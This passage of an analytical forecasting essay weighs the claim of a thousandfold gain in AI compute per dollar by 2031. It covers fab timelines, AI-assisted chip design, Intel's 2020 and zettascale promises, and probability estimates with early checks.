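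New chip factories take years to add supply. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. On either estimate, a factory begun in 2027 would contribute fully for only part of the period to 2031. TSMC has nearly 20 such projects under way, according to Focus Taiwan, so supply will grow considerably. The factories also need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expects these machines to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

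More capacity would lower prices mostly by cutting profit margins, a gain that buyers get only once.

### AI that designs chips

All these timetables assume that people will keep doing most of the research. The strongest reason to expect a break in the trend is that AI has begun to do some of this research, and commercial chip designs already use the results.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved the power, performance and area of parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14%, even though the designs were already heavily optimised. The models rewrote the code that describes the chip's circuits, then used standard engineering software to check that each new version behaved like the old one. OpenAI calls this roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, and has also confirmed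 single-digit percentage gains on its next flagship CPU.

OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models saved about 13% of the circuit area in Jalapeño's vector unit, which handles general parallel arithmetic, and 10% in its matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less space and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. These savings are in working silicon, but they apply only to parts of the chip. If the two units occupied two fifths of its area, the whole chip would shrink by 4 or 5%.

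AI models are also getting better at designing faster processors. OpenAI asked successive versions of its models to speed up two small open-source processors and tested the results on programs the models had not seen. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both processors. All the models did better designing a processor from written requirements than modifying an existing one, perhaps partly because a new design could leave out features the test didn't need.

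How much this could add to compute per dollar depends on what "a year of progress" means. If a year of this kind of work normally yields 14%, it supplies only part of the 49% a year by which compute per dollar has been growing. Suppose OpenAI's models found another 14% every five months for five years, with no sign of running out. Twelve rounds would give

1.14¹² ≈ 4.8x

Combining that with the 7.3x from the existing trend gives about 35x. This is still too high, because the trend already includes ordinary circuit improvements and because a best-case gain of 14% doesn't translate into an equal gain in cost.

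Jalapeño's overall performance is more impressive than those percentages. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced about as many tokens per dollar as the newer Rubin, although it was not yet using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once. They estimate that this technique cuts costs three- to fivefold. If Jalapeño gets the full benefit, it could be well ahead of the trend in delivered performance. But some of its cost advantage comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's larger one. The tests also used short requests, which are easier to optimise for than the long contexts of AI agents.

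### Speeding up all of hardware research

A larger break from the trend would require AI to speed up every source of progress at once. At 49% a year, a thousandfold gain in compute per dollar takes about 17 years. All hardware progress would have to run about 3.5 times as fast to reach it in five years. The table applies other speed-ups to the same trend.

| Speed of hardware progress | Growth per year | Gain in five years | Time to reach 1,000x |
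|---|---|---|---|
| Present rate | 1.5x | 7.3x | 17 years |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.8x | 20x | 12 years |
| 2 times | 2.2x | 54x | 8.7 years |
| 2.4 times | 2.6x | 120x | 7.2 years |
| 3 times | 3.3x | 400x | 5.8 years |
| 3.5 times | 4.0x | 1,100x | 4.9 years |

OpenAI's claim of a year's progress in five months on a set of circuits implies a 2.4x speedup. If manufacturing, memory, packaging and everything else sped up as much, chips would improve about 120x in five years, which would be extraordinary but still only about an eighth of the claimed thousandfold.

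There is a serious case that AI could affect the whole field. Researchers in every part of it spend much of their time on work that AI can increasingly do, such as writing code, running simulations and analysing results. Designing a new GPU now takes thousands of person-years, so cheaper design would also let companies make more specialised chips and replace them more often. The improvements could also compound. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as a loop in which better hardware supports better models, which then help improve the hardware.

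*GATE* offers a way to estimate how much extra research this would take. In its equations, the growth rate of hardware efficiency rises with research effort raised to a power. For labour, that power is about 0.4, so running 3.5 times as fast requires

3.5^(1/0.4) ≈ 23 times as much research labour

Improvements also get harder to find as chips get better. Once chips had improved a thousandfold, keeping up the pace would take about 86 times the present labour. Companies that can run very large numbers of AI agents might supply that much, but money spent in the usual way could not. *GATE* raises spending to a power of only 0.14, so a 3.5-fold speed-up would need nearly 8,000 times today's $100 billion a year, or about seven times the output of the world economy.

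The 0.4 is the weak point. *GATE* takes it from research on the chess program Stockfish, whose developers can test an idea on a computer, but hardware researchers often have to wait for a factory to make what they want to test. If waiting takes up a share w of each round of research and AI makes the rest instantaneous, research goes 1/w times as fast. A 3.5-fold speed-up is therefore possible only if waiting takes up less than 29% of each round.

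For Jalapeño, the steps after tape-out take about 26 of the 42 months (62%) between the first hiring and volume production. Eliminating the design time would make such a project 1.6 times as fast, which would give about a 25x improvement in five years. This calculation is too pessimistic for a company that overlaps the development of successive chips. AI can also eliminate some of the waiting. OpenAI's simulator predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so engineers can reject many bad ideas without building them. But no simulator can predict whether a new TSMC process will produce enough working chips. Engineers have to run wafers through the factory to find out.

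The speed-up would also have to begin soon. Companies have already designed most of the chips they will sell over the next two years. If those chips improve at the usual rate and progress then runs 2.4 times as fast for three years, the five-year gain is 39x. To reach 1,000x after the same delay, hardware research would have to run about five times as fast as it does now from the end of 2028.

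## Scoring the 2020 claim and Intel's zettascale plan

The phrase "1000x in compute by 2025" is Cutress's shorthand from his live blog of Koduri's keynote on 17 August 2020. Near the end of the talk, at 5:36 pm, he recorded a slide about where Intel would be in 2021, "milliwatts to Megawatts". A minute later he noted the Xe HP, a forthcoming Intel graphics processor, then the thousandfold figure, then the slogan "Exascale for everyone". His notes give no baseline, price or precision for the figure.

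Twenty minutes earlier, Koduri had made a more detailed forecast about transistor density. He expected 3x from refining the transistors then in use, 2x from a new type called nanowires, 3x from stacking nanowires, 2x from bonding whole wafers together and 2x from bonding dies onto wafers. These multiply to 72x, though he claimed only "50x easily" and expected the gains over "the next decade or more".

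A 50-fold gain over ten years is 7.1x in five years, and a 72-fold gain is 8.5x. Both are close to the 7.3x that the recent trend in compute per dollar gives, but the comparison makes the forecast look better than it should, because bonding wafers and dies adds silicon that the customer pays for. Without those two steps, the list comes to 18x over ten years, or 4.2x in five.

Heat also reduces the gain. With 50 times as many transistors in the same space, each one has to use a fiftieth of the power to avoid producing more heat. The Next Platform's *Building A Better Machine For An AI World* (2020) reports that Koduri's ways of cutting power included lowering the frequency, which makes each transistor do less work.

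NextBigFuture, a technology news site, combined these pieces into a headline about chips improving 1,000 times in five years. But the five-year timescale applied to "compute", a word that can cover whole data centres and software, while the timescale for the improvements to chips was a decade or more.

### What the thousandfold gain may have referred to

The best evidence of what Koduri meant is in The Next Platform's longer account. He described a near-term range of computing from a million artificial neurons in a sensor to exaflops in the cloud (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). He then called it "quite feasible" to widen the range to a billion neurons in a sensor and a zettaflop, or 10²¹ FLOP/s, in the cloud. Both ends grow by a factor of exactly 1,000. The first range matches the 2021 slide in Cutress's notes, so the second is very probably what Koduri meant for 2025. If so, his claim was about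 the largest systems anyone would run, with no limit on the number of chips.

Koduri later described the figure as a need, saying in *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri* (Cutress, 2022) that he had been talking for a while about "the need for 1000x more compute, or 1000x performance per watt improvement". He also mentioned his Hot Chips keynote, which he misdated to 2021.

Intel was using several other thousandfold figures that month. In slides from four days before the keynote, Intel (2020) promised graphics processors that would go "from Tera flops to Peta flops". On another slide, it said that software often unlocks more than a hundredfold gain for every tenfold gain from new hardware (10 × 100 = 1,000). In an editorial, Koduri (2020) mentioned research that might improve efficiency by 100x to 1,000x, including neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of nerve cells.

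A year later, at Hot Chips 2021, Intel made a similar but smaller claim. Its chief GPU architect, Blythe, showed a slide headed "500x increase in compute performance" for Ponte Vecchio, a large graphics processor for supercomputers. The baseline was Intel's previous best GPU, according to Cutress (2021) in *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog*. That baseline was very low because Intel had spent two decades making small graphics processors built into laptop and desktop chips.

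According to Intel's figures, the graphics part of its 2020 laptop chip, Tiger Lake, did 1,536 FP32 operations per clock cycle, or four times as many with 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). Ponte Vecchio has 128 cores, each doing 256 FP32 operations or 8,192 INT8 operations per cycle.

| Tiger Lake graphics | Ponte Vecchio | Gain per tick |
|---|---|---|
| FP32: 1,536 | FP32: 32,768 | 21x |
| INT8: 6,144 | INT8: 1,048,576 | 171x |
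| FP32: 1,536 | INT8: 1,048,576 | 683x |

Of the three comparisons, only the unfair one exceeds 500x. Intel may have used a different baseline. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Ponte Vecchio, Tiger Lake, Shortages and Data Streaming Accelerator* reports a claim of more than 500x per node (one computer within a larger machine) compared with 2019, and notes that Intel didn't explain what the 2019 node contained. If Koduri's 1,000x also started from Intel's laptop graphics, it would be weak evidence of progress in the industry.

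### From the A100 to the chips of 2025

A fair test compares the B300 of 2025 with the best AI chip on sale at the time of the keynote, Nvidia's A100, which had launched three months earlier. Nvidia specifies 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100 at FP16, without sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 at about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at FP16 and 14,000 trillion at FP4.

| Reading of "1000x" | 2020 | 2025 | Gain | Short of 1,000x by |
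|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at FP16 | A100: 312 trillion | B300: 2,250 trillion | 7.2x | 139x |
| Peak speed at the shortest floating-point format | A100, FP16: 312 trillion | B300, FP4: 14,000 trillion | 45x | 22x |
| Peak bit-operations | A100: 4,992 trillion | B300: 56,000 trillion | 11x | 89x |
| Bit-operations per dollar, Nvidia | A100: 0.64 | GB300: 2.33 | 3.6x | 275x |
| Bit-operations per dollar, best chip | A100: 0.64 | Google TPU v6e: 5.8 | 9.1x | 110x |

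The last two rows use Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. Google's chip looks better partly because Epoch AI prices it near cost. Amazon's Trainium2, priced the same way, reached 4.38, a gain of 6.8x.

The 45x figure favors Koduri's claim, because the A100 can also multiply 4-bit whole numbers, at 1,248 trillion operations a second. The B300 is only 11 times as fast as that. Counting sparsity for the B300 but not the A100 would at most double the 45x, to 90x.

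Higher prices offset most of the gain in speed. Nvidia's specification and Epoch AI's figures together imply that an A100 cost about $13,000 in 2025 dollars and a GB300 about $42,000. The price more than tripled while bit-operations rose 11- or 12-fold.

The 3.6x gain changes slightly depending on the dates used. If "by 2025" meant the start of the year, when the newest Nvidia chip in Epoch AI's data was the GB200, at 1.73, the gain is 2.7x. The gain could also be higher than 3.6x, because Epoch AI's score for the A100 is from 2023, when US consumer prices were about 16% higher than at the keynote. If buyers paid the same sticker price in 2020, the chip was more expensive in real terms, and the gain up to the GB300 rises to about 4.3x.

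A forecaster in 2020 who ignored the keynote and extended the trend in compute per dollar at launch prices, which was growing 33% to 41% a year, would have predicted a 4.1x to 5.5x improvement in five years. That is slightly too high for Nvidia's chips and too low for Google's, but far closer than 1,000x.

The claim looks strongest when measured by delivered performance on the work that suits new chips best. In Epoch AI's model of long-running agents, a GB300 is equivalent to about 25 H100s. If an H100 could handle four times as many of those agents as an A100, a GB300 would be equivalent to about 100 A100s. Four times is probably too high, since the A100 and H100 both have 80 gigabytes of memory.

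Intel's own products did no better. At the keynote, Koduri held up an Xe HP with four tiles, or pieces of silicon. TechPowerUp reported 10.6 trillion FLOP/s from a single tile, so four would reach about 42 trillion if they scaled perfectly. Ponte Vecchio, the fastest data-centre GPU Intel had brought to market by the end of 2025, does 45 trillion at FP32. It can also do 45 trillion at FP64, the 64-bit format that scientific simulations use, which makes it a much better supercomputer chip. But its FP32 speed is almost the same as the four-tile Xe HP's would be.

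Intel claimed that Ponte Vecchio was up to 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 2020 chip, the A100, according to Mujtaba's *Intel Details Ponte Vecchio GPU & Sapphire Rapids HBM Performance*. Intel's Gaudi 3, from a separate line of AI accelerators, has a higher peak of about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, six times the A100's.

The zettaflop in the cloud is the one reading that came true, at least at low precision. An exaflop at FP16 in 2020 took about 3,200 A100s, costing $41 million in 2025 dollars. A zettaflop at FP4 in 2025 took about 71,000 B300s, costing $3 billion if each sold for the same price as a GB300. Customers spent $32 billion on GB300s in the last quarter of 2025 alone, enough for roughly ten zettaflops. The thousandfold gain breaks down as

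73 (more money) × 4 (fewer bits) × 3.4 (everything else) ≈ 1,000

Koduri was therefore roughly right about how much AI computing the largest buyers would own. Better chips accounted for a small part of the increase, and most of those chips came from Nvidia.

### A zettaflop by 2027

In October 2021 Intel made a stricter claim. Its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told The Next Platform that Intel would reach zettascale in 2027 and be first "by a wide margin". He added, "1,000X in five years? That's pretty phenomenal." Zettascale here meant a single supercomputer running at one zettaflop in FP64 arithmetic.

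The starting point was Aurora, a supercomputer that Intel was building for Argonne National Laboratory and expected to exceed two exaflops at peak. The Next Platform calculated that a zettaflop machine made from the same parts would need 22 million GPUs and 24.7 gigawatts. If Intel doubled each node's computing power every year for five years without using more electricity per node, the machine would still draw 772 megawatts.

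Past progress suggested that reaching zettascale would take much longer than Intel planned. Supercomputers first passed a teraflop in 1997, a petaflop in 2008 and an exaflop in 2022, so the last two thousandfold steps took 11 and 14 years. Koduri acknowledged in his 2022 interview that Intel's timetable was shorter than any previous one. He also said that engineers had laid the foundations of exascale machines more than ten years before. On that schedule, the technology for a 2027 machine should have been in laboratories by 2017.

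A few weeks after the announcement, Koduri met Patrick Kennedy, who runs the website ServeTheHome, in a bar during a supercomputing conference and wrote out the plan on a notepad. ServeTheHome's *Raja’s Chip Notes Lay Out Intel’s Path to Zettascale* includes a photograph of the notes.

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 16x |
| Power and thermals | 2x |
| Data movement | 3x |
| Process | 5x |
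| Product | 480x |

Starting from two exaflops, this gives 960 exaflops. The machine was to use about as much power as Aurora, and Kennedy suggests 50 megawatts. Koduri admitted there were risks and some of the technology did not exist yet. The notes give the date as 2026 to 2028, though Kennedy may have suggested adding 2028.

Publishing the factors was to Intel's credit, because it let outsiders check them. The energy target alone looks close to impossible. A zettaflop from 50 megawatts requires

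10²¹ / (5 × 10⁷) = 2 × 10¹³ FP64 operations per joule

or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules each. OpenAI's Jalapeño uses about that much for an operation on 4-bit numbers. At FP64, with 16 times as many bits per number, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for today's kind of chip falls by a factor of 16², or 256, to

4.7 × 10¹⁵ / 256 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per joule

Intel was in effect planning to reach the estimated limit of conventional chips within six years, and to do so in a complete machine, including its memory, network and cooling. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, so the plan wasn't clearly physically impossible, but it left almost no room for imperfect engineering.

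### Checking the four factors

**Architecture** was the largest factor and caused the most argument. Kennedy wrote that the 16x involved "adopting similar math execution" to that of other companies. A reader asked whether this meant counting FP16 operations instead of FP64 ones, in which case the machine would do about 60 exaflops at FP64. Kennedy replied that he had been told the figure was for FP64. When Cutress interviewed Koduri, Koduri twice confirmed that the target was one machine at 64 bits, though he expected shorter formats to help with some workloads along the way.

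That establishes Intel's target but doesn't explain how Intel would achieve the 16x gain. Nvidia's gains from architecture came largely from block instructions, and Intel's GPUs already had units for such instructions. Koduri told Cutress that a 16-fold gain in performance was relatively easy and that the challenge was "doing it without burning the power". Intel's plan assumed constant power, so a 16-fold gain that used more power would not help.

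The 5x for **process** was too high. Ponte Vecchio's computing tiles used TSMC's N5 process. By TSMC's own figures for power savings, moving from N5 through N3E and N2P to A16, its most advanced process due by 2027, cuts energy about 2.7-fold. Intel's processes offered smaller gains. In Sieslack's *Intel Lays Out Path to Zettascale*, Jeff McVeigh, who ran Intel's supercomputing group, expected 18% more performance per watt from Intel 3 than from Intel 4, and up to another 15% from the next process, 20A. Together, those steps give at most 1.36x. Kennedy's account suggests that the 5x also included advanced packaging, but packaging saves energy mainly by shortening the distance that data travel, which was listed separately in the notes.

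Data movement could yield a 3x gain only if it used at least two thirds of the machine's energy, and at two thirds Intel would have to eliminate all of that use. Kennedy wrote that data movement can take a majority of the power, so a large gain was plausible, though probably less than 3x.

**Power and thermals** overlaps with everything else. Running chips at a 30% lower voltage would halve the energy of each switch (0.7² ≈ 0.49), but new manufacturing processes save energy partly by allowing lower voltages, so the same saving could be counted twice. When Cutress raised the overlap, Koduri said he also had in mind the electricity lost on its way to the chips. Each component has its own power supply, and combining components would reduce this loss. That saving is real and separate, but to provide a factor of two by itself, it would have to recover half of all the electricity.

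The factors also don't multiply if they act on different parts of the machine. Suppose that out of every 100 watts, 40 go on arithmetic and 60 on moving data. If the architecture makes arithmetic 16 times as efficient and data movement improves threefold, the power for the same work falls to

40/16 + 60/3 = 22.5 watts

That is a gain of 4.4x, compared with the 48x from multiplying 16 by 3. If the other two factors applied in full to everything, the total gain would be 44x and the machine would reach 89 exaflops. One of Kennedy's readers made a similar objection about overlap and expected 16x.

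Koduri's own estimate for conventional designs was also modest. He told Cutress that the most ambitious improvements inside a node would give about 10x, or 20x to 30x with every technology combined. The rest was to come from redesigning the whole system. Even after a 30x gain in the nodes, the redesign would have to provide another factor of 16, which means eliminating 94% of the power use. Aurora has more than 54,000 GPUs. At an assumed 500 watts each, they'd account for 27 of the 60 megawatts it was expected to draw, so there wasn't that much waste to remove.

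### What Intel delivered

Aurora was already late when Intel announced the zettascale plan. Intel had replaced the first design, a 180-petaflop machine based on a processor it abandoned, with one that was due in 2021 as the first American exaflop system. Ponte Vecchio and its companion processor were both delayed (insideHPC, *Intel Alters HPC-AI Roadmap*, 2023), and Frontier, which uses AMD chips, reached an exaflop first.

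Aurora eventually passed an exaflop. It ranks fourth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations at FP64. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the speeds and power use of the leading machines, from which their efficiency can be calculated.

| Machine | Measured speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Billion operations per joule |
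|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora, US | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| Jupiter Booster, Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 |
| *Intel's plan for 2027* | *1,000* | *50* | *20,000* |

Aurora's measured speed is about half the two-exaflop peak that Intel had announced. The Next Platform had expected about 1.7 exaflops in this test and wrote that efficiency below 50% would be "frankly terrible". LineShine reaches about 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

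The world's fastest machine would have to become 455 times as fast to reach a zettaflop. Cutress had pointed out to Koduri that the trend in the rankings led to about 10 exaflops in 2027. Even that now looks out of reach, since TOP500 (2026) reports no change in the top ten since June. All 500 machines together do 19.6 exaflops, 2% of a zettaflop. The list understates the world's computing power because the biggest buyers of chips put them into AI data centres, where FP64 matters little, but Intel chose FP64 as its measure.

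The products that were supposed to lead to zettascale never reached customers. Rialto Bridge, the successor to Ponte Vecchio, would have offered up to 30% more performance at up to 800 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel HPC Roadmap*. Intel cancelled it in March 2023, explaining in *Accelerating Customer Results with Accelerated Computing* that it was moving to a new GPU every two years.

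Falcon Shores was more important to the plan. According to Converge Digest, Intel described it in 2022 as a combined CPU and GPU, due in 2024, with more than five times the performance per watt. Even if it had arrived on time and met Intel's promises, the last phase of the plan would still have needed another 96x. Intel first delayed it to 2025 and dropped the combined design. In January 2025 the interim co-chief executive, Michelle Johnston Holthaus, announced that Falcon Shores would be only "an internal test chip" (Meyer, 2025, *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach*). Customers would have to wait for its successor, Jaguar Shores.

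By then Koduri had left to found a start-up. He resigned in March 2023, the month Intel cancelled Rialto Bridge. Gelsinger lost his job at the end of 2024, partly because Intel had fallen far behind in AI.

The date in Gelsinger's claim is still a year away, and the date in Koduri's notes may be two years away. Nobody has announced a machine that could meet either date, and building one takes years from the first contract to the final test, so the plan has effectively failed.

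### What Koduri got right

Koduri predicted where progress would come from better than how much there would be. He told the 2020 audience that shrinking transistors helped less than it used to and that packaging would have to make up the difference. Intel's slides from that month show why packaging mattered. Moving one bit between chips took 1.7 picojoules in an ordinary package and 0.15 when one chip was stacked on another. Intel expected a newer bonding method to bring this below 0.05. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and TSMC's plans for larger packages support Koduri's view of packaging. Ponte Vecchio combined 47 tiles from five manufacturing processes in one working product, a considerable feat of engineering even though few people bought it.

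He was also right about short number formats. In the 2020 slides, he promised a 16-bit format called BFLOAT16 across Intel's products, with "no visible loss in accuracy". The industry went further, to 4 bits. The move from FP16 to FP4 accounts for a factor of 6.2 in the 45x gain from the A100 to the B300, or nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Intel's later troubles also support Koduri's argument that an architecture's value depends on the breadth and depth of the software available for it. Nvidia had that software, and Intel's AI chips suffered without it. "It's not enough to just deliver the silicon," Holthaus said on the day she withdrew Falcon Shores.

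His answer about memory has also held up well. When he was asked how memory could become ten times as efficient, he said a tenfold gain didn't sound too hard, but that memory was "also a big business problem", as the 2026 shortage has shown.

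## Giving the claim a probability and checking it as time passes

A thousandfold gain in compute per dollar by the end of 2031 looks very unlikely, but a forecaster still has to give it a probability. Orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, make this easier because the sources of progress multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. The current trend of 49% a year gives 7.3x in five years, which is 0.87 orders of magnitude, while a thousandfold gain is 3.

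Suppose the forecaster draws a bell curve centred on 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a figure chosen for illustration. This gives about two chances in three that the gain will be between 2.9x and 18x. The claim lies

(3 − 0.87) / 0.4 ≈ 5.3 standard deviations

above the centre, and the chance of landing that far out is about 1 in 20 million.

### Why 1 in 20 million is wrong

Nobody knows the spread well enough to support such a number. The chance is about 1 in 5,400 if the standard deviation is 0.6, but about 1 in 260 if it is 0.8.

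Past changes in the trend also show that a bell curve of this width makes large surprises too rare. In Nordhaus's data, the rate of improvement jumped in 1985 from 2.9x per five years to 41x, so a forecast that extended the old rate would have been too low by 1.1 orders of magnitude. An error that large is nearly three standard deviations and should happen about once in 500 tries, but it happened once in the five decade-to-decade changes since 1945.

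The bell curve describes what happens if the trend continues with some noise, so it leaves out the chance that the trend breaks. Even a small chance of a break matters far more than the noise. If there is a 1% chance of a break, and a 1% chance that a break would be big enough to make the claim true, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000, which is 2,000 times the probability from the bell curve.

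Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* asked users of the forecasting website how much graphics performance a dollar would buy, measured by a standard benchmark. For one of the dates it covered, the result was below 40. The 45 forecasters had given that a 2% chance, and their median forecast was 68.

### How earlier forecasts of compute prices did

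In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford enough computing to train an AI that would transform the economy. Her estimate depended on how many FLOP a dollar would buy, counting the useful work a chip does over its life. She expected about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, and in 2022 she raised that forecast to 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked a similar question in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of the superforecasters answered this question. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted their median forecast for the end of 2024 to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

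There are two rough ways to check these forecasts. The first is to extrapolate from Epoch AI's figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for the best chips of 2023. At 26% growth a year, that reaches about 6 × 10¹⁸ by the start of 2025. The second is to calculate from the price of a chip. An H100 bought for $28,000 in 2024 and used for four years at half its peak FP16 speed does about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

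| Forecast for around the start of 2025 | FLOP per dollar | Compared with Epoch AI's estimate | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 15x too low | 6x too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 9x too low | 3x too low |
| Cotra, 2022 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6x too low | 1.7x too high |

The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because the tournament question was about retail prices and big companies pay less. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was outside their 90% interval more than a year before the date they were forecasting.

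The worst errors were about the present rather than the future. Cotra had started from Nvidia's V100, although the A100 offered two to three times as much performance per dollar. She had also used rental prices that were two to three times what large companies paid, and assumed that programs used a third of a chip's peak speed when they were soon using half. Taking the middle of each range, the corrections multiply to

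2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

which accounts for her whole revision. Many of the superforecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As one team pointed out, they were predicting future prices worse than those that buyers could already get.

Their growth rates were closer. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years from 2025, a 4x gain in five years. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that it halves every 4.1 years, a 2.3x gain over the same span. Both are below the recent 7.3x, but these forecasts cover decades and there has been little time to check them.

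Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, based their projection of performance per dollar on the improvement from the A100 to the H100. That was 2.1x in about three years, or roughly 27% a year, which they extended to about 38x over fifteen years. Their rate implies a gain of 1.7x from early 2023, when the H100 was the newest chip, to the GB300's arrival in mid-2025. After inflation, the actual gain was also about 1.7x at FP16, but 2.9x in bit-operations, which include the GB300's fast FP4 mode. So their projection is on track for work that needs 16-bit numbers, but too low if 4-bit numbers are enough.

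They also gave a 6% probability to a gain of about 1,000x over the H100 by 2043, and 2% to a gain of 10,000x or more. The current trend would reach 1,000x by about 2040, so their combined 8% looks low unless growth slows. It is still a useful comparison for the five-year claim, which predicts the same gain in a quarter of the time.

### A two-part estimate

A better estimate multiplies two probabilities:

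P(claim) = P(break) × P(at least 1,000x by the deadline, given a break)

In Nordhaus's record, growth sped up sharply at one of five transitions between decades, which suggests about a 10% chance in any five years. AI's growing role in chip design is a reason to raise that estimate, so suppose the chance of a sharp speedup by 2031 is 20%.

For the second part, suppose that a break would most likely bring a gain of about 100x. That is a little less than if all hardware progress sped up by the 2.4 times that OpenAI reported for some circuits. With a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, 1,000x lies 1.7 standard deviations above this, and the chance of reaching it is about 5%. The estimate is therefore

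0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

The table shows how the answer moves with the inputs.

| Chance of a break | Typical gain after a break: 50x | 100x | 200x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Someone who thinks AI will soon take over most hardware research might choose the bottom right corner, while someone who expects factories to determine the speed of progress might choose the top left. All of these answers are thousands of times higher than the bell curve's, but none makes the claim likely.

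Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same approach for a replacement for the transistor. They gave a 20% chance that someone would invent a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it would be more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers could then scale it up in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance of having such a device at scale by 2043. This is a reasonable warning about exotic hardware, but it leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up work on ordinary chips, which is the main reason for the earlier 20% estimate.

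They list six major improvements to transistors and the tools for making them, each of which took roughly 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production. So a break in the trend that reaches customers by 2031 would probably have to come from something that already works in a laboratory, or from AI shortening that delay enormously.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. Multiplying two is safer, provided that the second is estimated as if the first event had already happened. If hardware progress has already broken its trend, AI is probably doing remarkable things, and a very large gain is more likely than it seems today.

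### Peak chip speed and rack speed

The same method gives very different answers for other versions of the claim. If the claim is about the peak speed of a single chip at any precision, Nvidia's long-run growth of 62% a year at FP16 implies an 11x gain in five years. Halving the number of bits per value once more could double that to 22x. If a break in the trend multiplies the gain by the same factor as before, about 14, the typical result is 300x and the chance of reaching 1,000x by 2031 is about 4%.

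Heat makes that too generous. A chip 1,000 times as fast as AMD's MI455X would do 4 × 10¹⁹ FP4 operations a second. Even if it reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit, it would draw

4 × 10¹⁹ / (4.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 8,500 watts

An even shorter number format would ease the problem, so 2% seems fairer than zero.

A rack can also get faster by holding more chips. If the largest systems sold as a rack in 2031 have 576 chips, eight times as many as AMD's Helios, and chips keep improving on trend, their peak speed would be about 180 times that of Helios. With a wider spread to allow for the uncertain number of chips, the calculated chance of 1,000x is about 20%. Heat is again a problem, because a rack 1,000 times as fast as Helios would draw about 15 megawatts even at ten times the efficiency of OpenAI's Jalapeño. Halving the chance to 10% is a crude way to allow for this.

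If the company compares its new rack with a server of eight MI455X chips, the number of chips alone supplies 72x.

| What has to improve 1,000x by the end of 2031 | Gain on trend | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 7x | 1% |
| Peak speed of one chip, any precision | 22x | 2% |
| Peak speed of a rack, compared with a 72-chip rack | 180x | 10% |
| Peak speed of a rack, compared with an 8-chip server | 1,600x | 70% |

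The last two rows are the least certain, because a manufacturer can decide how many cabinets to call a rack.

### Early checks

Readers can start checking the claim before 2031. Steady growth to a thousandfold in five years would mean a gain of about 4x after one year and 16x after two. If compute per dollar stays on its current trend instead, the annual growth needed in the remaining time rises quickly.

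| Years since the start | Gain if the claim is on schedule | Gain on the current trend | Yearly growth needed from then on, if the trend has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 4x |
| 1 | 4x | 1.5x | 5x |
| 2 | 16x | 2.2x | 8x |
| 3 | 63x | 3.3x | 17x |
| 4 | 250x | 4.9x | 200x |

One slow year is weak evidence against the claim because progress is uneven. The cost of sequencing a genome fell only 1.5-fold in the year before it fell 21-fold.

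Bayes' rule shows how far to move after two years. Start with a 1% chance that the claim is true. Suppose that a true claim would have a 15% chance of showing less than 4x by then, because the break might come late, and a false one a 95% chance. If the gain is in fact below 4x, the probability falls to

(0.01 × 0.15) / (0.01 × 0.15 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16%

A gain of 16x would be much more informative. If the chance of seeing it were 50% when the claim is true and only 0.5% when it is false, seeing it would raise the claim's probability from 1% to about 50%.

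Product announcements give an even earlier signal. During 2027, chipmakers will describe many of the products that customers can buy in quantity at the end of 2028. If nobody announces a chip with close to 16 times today's performance per dollar, progress is already behind the claimed pace.

### A question that forecasters can settle

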